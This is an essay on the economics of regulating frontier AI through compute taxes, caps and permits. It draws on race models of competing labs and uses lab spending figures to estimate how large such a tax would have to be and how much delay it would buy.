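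The mispricing is real, but the premise that later copies add little risk fits some dangers better than others. Later copies can add a lot of misuse risk, because every additional lab with the model is another target for thieves and another company whose safeguards might fail. A close follower may also push the leader to hurry. A tax on computing operations also already charges latecomers less. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a lab that matches the pioneer two years later owes a quarter as much.

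A government could try to fix the price by taxing only the operations above some fraction of the largest run so far. Suppose the record is 1 unit and a lab trains a model with 10. If the tax starts at 30 percent of the record, the lab pays tax on 9.7 units. The record is now 10, so a second lab that copies the run pays tax on 7. If the tax instead starts at the record itself, the first lab pays tax on 9 units and the second pays none.

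The second version rewards labs for letting others go first, which a government trying to slow the frontier would welcome. But a lab that passed the frontier with a better method and a smaller run would owe nothing. To tax that lab, the government would have to assess what its model can do.

A cap on each company restrains only the leaders, and felipecalerof acknowledges that followers would then catch up, which makes some risks worse. With so few labs at the frontier, a government could also decide on each very large training run separately instead of setting a single price or limit for all of them.

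### Combining a tax with a cap

A government can combine a tax with a fixed limit. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines tradable pollution licenses with two prices. A firm can exceed its licenses by paying a fixed fee for each extra unit of pollution, and the government pays the firm a smaller amount for each license it leaves unused. The fee limits what firms have to spend if cleaning up proves very expensive, and the payment gives them a reason to clean up more than the licenses require if it proves cheap. As Weitzman notes, the best mix can't do worse than a tax or a cap alone, because the regulator can set the mix so that only one part has any effect.

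For catastrophic risk, a tax with a firm cap above it makes more sense than copying the fee for exceeding the licenses, because the fee would let a rich lab buy its way past the danger point. In the example in which disaster begins at 6 units, suppose a tax of 7 is combined with a cap just below 6. Labs use 3 units in the low case and almost 6 in the high case, for an average net gain of about 14.25. This is slightly more than the tax of 8 achieves and clearly more than the cap of 5. With the added 10 percent chance of very high demand, the combination yields about 18.8, compared with 16.5 for the cap of 5. felipecalerof proposes a combination of this kind, with a rising tax on research compute and a hard cap above it.

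Below the cap, a tax rate that rises with compute use can follow rising harm, but it makes a large user pay more than a small one for the same extra unit. A large lab may then give up work that is worth more than the work a small lab continues. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, find that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure about costs across the industry, and flatter when it can see more of the differences between firms. A government that can't predict how much labs will pay for compute should therefore lean toward a steep schedule, but less so if it can see how the labs differ.

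### Tradable permits

Under a permit system, a government fixes the total and lets companies trade shares of it. The total is as certain as under a cap, and each unit goes to the company that will pay the most. That allocation is the main attraction of permits for pollution. In AI, however, the highest bidder may be the lab closest to a dangerous capability, a situation felipecalerof lists as an exception to the usual case for letting the market decide.

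Theory gives some support to this worry. Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, shows that fixed individual limits can beat tradable ones when the things the government regulates aren't perfect substitutes. If the benefits of restricting them are independent, tradable permits are never the best choice among taxes, fixed limits and tradable permits. Computing operations at the frontier and at a startup are poor substitutes in this sense, because cutting one at the startup doesn't make up for adding one at the frontier.

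Weitzman compares a fixed tax and a fixed limit with permits that companies can save or borrow between years. Over two periods, he finds that either the tax or the limit is always better than the flexible permits. Suppose σ² is 4 in each period, the errors are independent, C″ is 1 and harm per unit is constant. The flexible permits then beat the fixed limit by 2, but the tax beats the fixed limit by 4. If harm rises steeply enough for the limit to beat the tax, the limit also beats the flexible permits. Saving permits would also let an AI lab collect several years' worth for one enormous training run.

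*AI Cap-and-Trade*, the permit design from January 2026, aims to limit energy use and help smaller companies. It covers only the computing companies use to run finished models for customers, and exempts training on the grounds that a general cap would harm research. Companies receive their allowances for free, so that they don't move abroad to avoid buying them. Each company's allowance is the number of operations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and an adjustment factor.

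The allowance limits power, so a more efficient company can perform more operations. Suppose a company's output is 100 units, the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of output, and the adjustment factor is 1. The company receives 90 units of power. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of output, it can produce 112.5 units. Such an allowance suits a government that wants to save energy, but it would not slow AI.

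The paper's mathematical model is simple. A company that uses x operations suffers a performance loss of 1/xᵏ and pays a for each operation, where k describes how quickly more computing reduces the loss. The first theorem gives the amount the company chooses without any regulation:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1))

The second adds permits that companies can buy or sell at a price b:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

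Since a + b is larger than a, the company uses less computing. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, its use falls by half. The number of free permits affects the company's income but not how much computing it uses, because it can't sell a permit it has used, even one it got for free.

However, the model takes the permit price as given, so it shows only that a charge of b reduces computing. A tax of b would have the same effect. In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits the government issued. If the government issued more than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and companies would compute as much as before.

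### Taxing a technology whose harms are still unknown

Weitzman's regulator chooses once and doesn't learn. With a new technology, it might be better to go slowly and see what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a fast-improving technology sector by sector. The technology may turn out to be badly harmful. If it is, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some sectors that have already adopted the technology can't switch back.

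Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that a technology is harmful. Suppose society initially puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, and a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent. A sector should adopt the technology only when its gain that year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. If half of the sectors can't switch back, a sector's yearly chance of getting stuck is 1 percent at the start and about 0.4 percent after ten years. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

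Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, when the damage from a disaster would be large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also strengthens the case for waiting, because more of the technology's benefits lie in the distant future and a short delay reduces their value only slightly.

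In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if they ignore part of the damage it does. Taxes can correct this completely, but only if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A uniform tax generally can't, because the sectors where the technology does the most harm aren't always the ones where it earns the least. The paper's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. If separate rates are impractical, a government can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the paper's tentative policy conclusion as a machine learning tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors.

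A tax on training compute is uniform in this sense, because the same AI model may later serve hospitals and propagandists. The economic model also covers the use of a technology, not its invention, and assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the economist Joshua Gans instead assumed that people learn about harms by using AI. He reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that faster adoption can be right as long as it is reversible.

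Guerreiro and colleagues add disagreement about the risk. In their model, a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. Suppose the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that a new model will do $50 billion of harm, while the developer sees a 1 percent chance. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $500 million and releases any model it expects to earn more than that, even though the regulator puts society's expected loss at $5 billion. The regulator could multiply the tax by ten, but a developer that shared the regulator's view would then expect to pay $50 billion and hold back models worth releasing.

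Charging the regulator's own estimate of $5 billion in advance would avoid this problem but distort the developer's decision about whether to test the model on a small group first. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and the charge to fall afterward, so it values testing differently than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release.

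They recommend a two-step rule. The regulator first either permits full release or requires a test with a limited number of users. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the AI model widely or must withdraw it. In their economic model, this rule achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. The rule works more like a fixed limit than a tax, since the regulator controls how many people use the AI model. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing to test this way.

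The same economists reached a different conclusion in an earlier version (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023). Neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own, and the rule that came close to the best outcome was compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. The change shows how much such results depend on the details of the model. In the 2026 version, harm grows with the number of users, so the analysis leaves out harm before release, such as from the theft of a model or an accident inside the lab. Controlling those risks would require a rule that applied during training.

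### What happens as compute becomes more valuable

A fixed tax and a fixed cap both become increasingly miscalibrated as AI improves, but in different directions. In the earlier example, labs value the next unit at 14 − q. The table compares a tax of 7 with a cap of 7 as better models and larger markets raise this value to 20 − q and then to 28 − q. The tax and the cap have the same effect at the start.

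| Value of the next unit | Use with no rule | Use under a tax of 7 | Use under a cap of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 − q | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 − q | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 28 − q | 28 | 21 | 7 |

If the tax stays the same, it cuts use by half at first, then by 35 percent and finally by 25 percent. To hold use at 7 units, the government would have to raise the tax to 13 and then to 21. The cap keeps use at 7 units without any change, but the gap between what labs use and what they want to use grows from 7 units to 21. Lifting the cap at the end would quadruple compute use, while repealing the unchanged tax would raise it by a third.

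AI policy writers call this gap an overhang. Because chips and methods also keep improving under a cap, capability could jump by even more than compute when the cap ends. felipecalerof concludes that a six-month pause might gain little time overall.

A pause could even shorten the time that matters most, which felipecalerof calls the critical window. In this period, models are advanced enough for researchers to study a danger directly but not yet advanced enough to cause it. If labs catch up quickly after a pause, they may pass through the window faster than they would have without the pause.

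A growing overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce. As methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level, and whoever breaks the rule gains a bigger lead. However, felipecalerof accepts that a cap lasting several years might slow the improvement of chips, and so the growth of the overhang, because chipmakers would sell fewer chips and have less reason to invest. felipecalerof supports these arguments with reasoning and sketched curves. The arguments are convincing for a short pause, but the size of the jump after a long one is much less certain.

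A government could avoid both problems by changing the rule as it learned more. Weitzman observed that if a regulator could adjust the rule continually and producers responded at once, his comparison of prices and quantities wouldn't matter. Legislatures change tax rates slowly, so felipecalerof suggests writing the changes into the law in advance, so that restrictions tighten or loosen on a schedule unless officials intervene. A cap could rise a little each year to relieve some of the pressure, and a tax rate could rise to keep up with what labs are willing to pay.

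## What models of competing labs say a tax must overcome

Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits takes as given how much each company values another unit. But a frontier lab's demand for compute also depends on what its rivals do, because finishing second may be worth much less than finishing first. Economists have built several models of this race, and one is specific enough to give a rough figure for the charge that would cancel the incentive to race.

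### A race with a shared danger

Gan models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest.

A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, which only one lab gets. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals therefore wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third of the time. But speed also adds danger, because safety researchers have less time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab tries to maximize its expected value:

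e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

- H is the total danger built up at all the labs, and e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens.
- T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent.
- B is what the lab is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

Suppose a lab's expected value is $1 trillion, after discounting and allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Half comes from business it would have anyway, and half from a one-in-three chance at a $1.5 trillion prize. Finishing a month before its rivals raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $25 billion. Receiving everything a month sooner is worth another $2.5 billion.

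On the other side is the danger. Let V be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises if every lab takes one more month. If only one of N labs takes the extra month, the chance rises by just V/N, because the model divides the danger equally among them. A lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here κ measures how much a head start helps (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value (0.5). Labs speed up until the two sides are equal. Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

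V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that slows every lab by the same amount changes this in two ways. All of V now counts, and the prize no longer matters because no lab gains a head start. What remains is the cost of waiting:

V = r

With the model's numbers, racing labs accept another month of delay only if it improves everyone's chances by at least 8.3 percent, while labs under the common rule accept it for 0.25 percent. Racing labs put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Labs under the common rule put in 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

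### How much of this is assumed

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and most of them are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The discount rate, the size of the prize, the growth of compute and the 50 percent research share are assumptions. Gan set κ to the value that makes racing labs pick that share. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be for labs to race at that speed despite so much danger, but it can't show that a commercial prize drives real labs to race.

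The very slow pace under a common rule also depends on the assumption that safety researchers keep learning while labs hold back capabilities. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous AI models, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model leaves out labs' income from customers during the takeoff period.

Competition for the prize and labs' disregard for the danger to each other both add to the risk, but the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop to 6 percent that comes from removing both. If labs instead start by counting all the danger they cause, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterward accounts for only 39 percent of the total drop. The two causes multiply each other, because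 a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to any private gain. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

### The charge that would cancel the race

Gan doesn't calculate a tax, but the racing condition implies one. The calculation that follows is an addition to the paper.

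Suppose a lab loses a fraction c of its expected value for every month it finishes before a target date. Its gain from speed is then smaller by c:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N − c

For labs to choose the coordinated pace, V must equal r. Substituting r for V and solving gives

c = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N

With three labs, c = 2/3 × (0.0025 + 0.0375) = 0.0267, or about 2.7 percent a month, which is roughly $27 billion for the $1 trillion lab in the first month. This matches the dollar figures above, where the lab gains $27.5 billion by finishing a month early and bears about $0.8 billion of the added danger, leaving $26.7 billion for the charge to cancel. Of that, $25 billion offsets the incentive to win the prize and only $1.7 billion covers the danger to the other two labs, because little danger remains at such a slow pace.

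Any two cases with the same V have the same research share, so smaller charges can be matched to cases Gan worked out for other purposes.

| Charge per month of earlier arrival | For a $1 trillion lab | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25% | $12.5 billion | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 1.83% | $18.3 billion | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
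| 2.5% | $25 billion | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.67% | $26.7 billion | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 1.83 percent charge equals the danger that each lab causes the other two at that pace. Pigou would have set it this way if the other labs' exposure to catastrophe were the only harm. The charge helps a lot, but the catastrophe still happens a third of the time because the prize still rewards speed.

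The effect is also very uneven. Nearly half of the full charge produces 11 months of delay, while the final step from 2.5 to 2.67 percent adds 14. A government aiming for the slowest pace would have to set the rate almost exactly right, or design the charge so that too high a rate did no damage. A charge that applies only before a target date would do this, because a lab that keeps to the date owes nothing however high the rate is. In practice, it would work like a fixed limit with a penalty. A tax on every chip-hour has no such date, so too high a rate would slow labs more than intended.

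The charge also has to be a percentage. A lab that finished 14 months before rivals that kept to the coordinated pace would raise its expected value by about 40 percent, or $400 billion. A flat charge of $26.7 billion a month would total $373 billion, which is less than the lab would gain.

I would not put much weight on the 2.7 percent itself. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the required charge falls to about 0.5 percent a month, or $5 billion for the same lab. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed and the risk is 75 percent, it rises to about 3.4 percent. The charge is lower when the risk is lower because of how Gan fitted the prize. When the danger is smaller, a smaller prize is enough to explain why labs race, so a smaller charge can cancel it.

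No tax authority could observe how many months early a lab had finished, so a tax on compute would have to produce the same incentive indirectly. Its rate would depend on how much time an extra chip-hour saves.

### One lab's restraint and a charge on all

Gan finds that if one lab adopts the coordinated research share by itself, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. The lab that slowed would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. A charge that fell on only one lab would have the same result.

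A charge on every lab does not change their relative positions, and the labs could gain from it. In this model, a lab's chance of reaching the end without a catastrophe is 25 percent at the racing pace and 94 percent at the coordinated pace. Each lab's expected value is more than three times as high at the coordinated pace, even after discounting for the four extra years. But a voluntary agreement to keep that pace would not hold in the model, because each lab could gain by breaking it.

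The labs' most recent joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't mention pace. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed the voluntary agreement on September 29, 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, set up a team to check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord includes no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide what their own oversight covers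 and how extensive it is.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from each month saved. The accord could make the race safer, but labs would offset part of the improvement by going faster. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. In the model, labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Writing the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but would not change how labs respond. The model can't be used to predict how well the audits would work.

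Under the accord, the companies also meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow their research would probably raise more serious ones. A tax imposed by Congress would avoid that problem.

### When dearer compute makes AI less safe

Gan assumes that a fixed share of compute goes to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets labs choose that share, so a higher price for compute can reduce safety work as well as capability research.

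Suppose a lab uses P units of compute to improve performance and S units to improve safety. Performance grows in proportion to P^β. Safety grows in proportion to S^α but falls as the system becomes more capable, at a rate given by θ. Putting these together, safety is proportional to

S^α / P^(θβ)

If the lab doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). This factor is less than one when θ is greater than α/β, so the larger system is more dangerous even though the lab has doubled its safety work. If the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely in that case, but more likely when θ is less than α/β.

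For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is θ = 1. Two labs each have odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. A tax then leads both labs to halve both uses of compute.

| Strength of the tradeoff | Each lab's odds after the tax | Chance that neither lab causes a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 2 (capability makes safety much harder) | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
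| θ = 0.5 (capability makes safety slightly harder) | 7.6 to 1 | 78% |

Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly as the models grew, and Jensen and colleagues mention this result as a possible example of the case where cheaper compute helps. But the experiment measured how politely and safely chatbots answered people, which is weak evidence about systems that might escape control. People who want to slow frontier AI generally believe that control gets harder quickly as capability rises. If they are right, θ is high and the tax helps. Someone who thinks safety work mostly needs more compute has a reason to oppose the tax.

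Jensen and colleagues found the condition by running calculations with many sets of numbers, and they don't offer a general proof. It also applies only to identical labs. When one lab turns compute into performance more efficiently than the other and the tradeoff is fairly steep, cheaper compute for the leader is better for safety than cheaper compute for the follower, because a leader that is well ahead can be more careful. This is a problem for tax schedules like felipecalerof's, under which large users pay a higher rate. Such a schedule gives followers a discount, and a closer race may lead both labs to take less care over safety.

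In a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen is unenthusiastic about price changes alone and suggests that charges or discounts tied to what a lab does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better. An exemption for safety compute would follow the same logic because it would make S cheaper relative to P, whereas a uniform tax raises the price of both.

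### More labs

In Gan's model, labs race harder when there are more of them. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research and run a 53 percent risk. Three put in 50 percent, and four put in the maximum of 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. But the charge needed to bring them to the coordinated pace hardly changes. By the formula above, it is 2.4 percent a month for two labs, 2.7 for three and 2.6 for four. An additional rival gives each lab more to win by getting ahead, but also makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's total value.

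*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work), because dropping out would not protect a firm from the catastrophe and would end its chance of winning.

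More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it more dangerous only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With fewer firms, some of the extra resources can go to safety and make the outcome safer. A compute tax in such a market would therefore delay AGI but might make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

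The three economists are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. According to the University of Chicago article, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. The model's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a slight slowdown by one lab produces no immediate response. A government therefore can't count on a tax to slow the other labs just because it slows the leading one.

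### When labs slow down without a tax

Gan's model has labs choose a speed once and never react to each other, whereas real labs watch their rivals and can speed up or pause at any time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

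If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing can't last, because a firm does better by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down. In between, either racing or keeping pace with safety knowledge can last, because each firm will do what the other does.

Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 percent a year. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, both firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The firms then always race if that risk is below 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent they could race or pace, and above 20 percent only pacing is stable.

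Fudenberg and Koh don't include a tax, but one is easy to add to their model. If a charge on progress meant that a year of racing raised profits by 30 percent instead of 40, the two cutoffs would fall to 5 and 15 percent. Firms facing an 8 percent risk could then sustain a slow pace, which they couldn't before. At a 17 percent risk, where firms might previously have been stuck in a race, racing would no longer be stable. A charge could therefore work at a lower rate than Gan's model implies, because it would only have to make mutual restraint stable, and the threat of a renewed race would then keep firms from speeding up.

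*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) disputes an assumption behind this hopeful result, that a larger shared danger makes firms more cautious. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two labs $100 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening whichever lab deploys first. A lab that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces an expected loss of $10 billion whether it goes first or waits. Its decision therefore depends only on the advantage of going first, however large the danger is. To stop the race, Tan would make the lab that deploys liable for both labs' losses, or have the winner share the prize.

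Which model fits better depends mainly on whether a lab that holds back can get its rivals to hold back too. Tan assumes a race in which the rival will deploy by default. That seems too pessimistic for a handful of American labs that hire from each other and talk to the same regulators, but more plausible for a race between countries. One advantage of a tax over liability is that the government collects it before a disaster, since afterward there may be no company left to sue.

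Mutual restraint also requires labs to notice when a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see the progress. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if the delay is below a certain length. Rivals could learn of progress sooner if outside evaluators worked inside the labs, or if the government promptly published the records needed for a tax on research compute. Those records would show how much compute a lab had used, but a lab with a much better method could still be further ahead than its compute use would indicate.

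## Calculations of how large the tax would have to be

In the example based on Gan's model, a $1 trillion lab gains $27.5 billion by finishing a month before its rivals. A tax has to outweigh rewards of that size, and the companies that would pay it already spend enormous amounts on compute and have ways to raise more money.

### What frontier labs spend

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion that quarter. Compute and infrastructure made up about 57 percent of those operating expenses.

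Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations (filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic evidently preferred to pay more for compute than to wait for cheaper capacity.

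OpenAI is further from making a profit. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that $16 billion of that spending, or 47 percent, went to cloud compute. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so its costs were about $21 billion. If it spread its planned $50 billion of compute spending evenly over 2026, compute made up about 60 percent of those costs.

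A 100 percent tax on all compute would therefore raise both companies' total costs by roughly half if they changed nothing else. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, are far larger, at $895.4 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, 2026).

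These totals imply a price for an hour of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI had about 900,000 on average and used 7.9 billion chip-hours in 2025. Dividing $16 billion by that gives $2.03 per chip-hour, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed.

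In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses about 30 percent of this capacity. On these assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 93 million chip-hours and cost about $185 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run ten times as large would cost $1.85 billion. Neither figure includes staff or preliminary experiments.

### Setting the rate by the harm

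A Pigouvian tax for a possible catastrophe equals the loss multiplied by the added chance that it happens. If a training run adds a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year of world output, the tax would be $100 billion. For the $185 million run, that is about $1,080 on each $2 chip-hour.

The bill rises and falls in proportion to the risk estimate:

| Added chance of a $100 trillion loss | Tax on the run | Tax as a share of its $185 million cost |
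| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 54% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 540% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 5,400% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 54,000% |

Estimates from people who study AI risk span a wider range than this table. The lower of Gan's two main scenarios has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period. If 30 frontier models contributed equally to that risk, each would add just under 1 percent, and the tax on each would be nearly $1 trillion. A skeptic who put the added risk at one in a million would set the tax at $100 million. No experiment can settle which estimate is right. People may also disagree about the size of the loss, since $100 trillion is too low if the catastrophe could kill everyone.

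Disagreement about the risk affects a lab's tax bill more than its decision to train a model. If a new model would put a $1 trillion lab one month ahead, that lead is worth $27.5 billion. The lab would cancel the training run if the tax were more than about $27.3 billion, which corresponds to an official risk estimate above 2.7 in 10,000. Officials who estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and 1 percent would set taxes that differ tenfold, but the lab would cancel the run in both cases. It would go ahead if officials estimated the risk at either one in a million or one in 10,000. The exact estimate changes the outcome only if it is close to the threshold, which depends on how much the model is worth to the lab.

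The size of the tax also depends on what would happen without the training run. If a rival would train an equally dangerous model two months later anyway, the first run adds only the danger of having such a model two months sooner, plus any danger from having a second one. Taxing each model for its full danger would then charge for some of the same harm twice.

### The delay from a one-off tax

A government could avoid estimating the harm by choosing a pace and looking for the price that produces it. The simplest case is a lab with a fixed budget for compute. A tax at rate t, where 1 means 100 percent, divides the amount it can buy by 1 + t. If the lab's compute grows by a factor of G every year, it takes this many years to get back to where it would have been:

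delay = ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. With G at 4, a 100 percent tax halves a lab's compute and delays the lab by ln(2)/ln(4) years, or six months. The last column below uses a growth factor of 2.5. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

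| Tax rate | Delay if compute grows 4x a year | Delay if compute grows 2.5x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 9.1 months |
| 300% | 12 months | 18 months |
| 900% | 20 months | 30 months |

Each additional percentage point of tax adds less delay as the tax rises. With fourfold annual growth, the first six months of delay require a 100 percent tax, the next six another 200 percentage points, and the six after that another 400.

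The lab also pays the tax every year, but the tax delays it only once. Six months after the tax begins, the lab has as much compute as it would have had at the start without the tax. From then on its compute grows at the old rate, so it stays six months behind where it would have been.

A six-month delay in compute may mean a shorter delay in capability, because methods also improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts this improvement at about 3.5-fold a year. If methods kept improving at that rate despite the tax, a 100 percent tax would delay a given capability by about three months. If new methods come mostly from experiments that need the taxed compute, the delay would be closer to six months.

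### How much labs cut back

A lab may not keep its budget fixed. The price elasticity of its demand is the percentage by which it cuts its purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. A fixed budget is an elasticity of 1, because the lab buys half as much when the price doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, it buys 29 percent less when the price doubles, and at 2 it buys 75 percent less. If the elasticity, E, is the same at every price, the formula becomes

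delay = E × ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

A 100 percent tax then buys three months at an elasticity of 0.5 and a full year at an elasticity of 2.

### Slowing growth year after year

To make compute grow more slowly for good, a government has to keep raising the tax. Suppose it wants compute to double every year instead of quadrupling. After one year the lab should have half as much as it would have had without the tax, after two years a quarter, and after three years an eighth. At an elasticity of 1, the price including tax must therefore be twice, four times and then eight times the price without it. In general, if G* is the growth factor the government wants, the rate after n years is

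t = (G / G*)^(n/E) − 1

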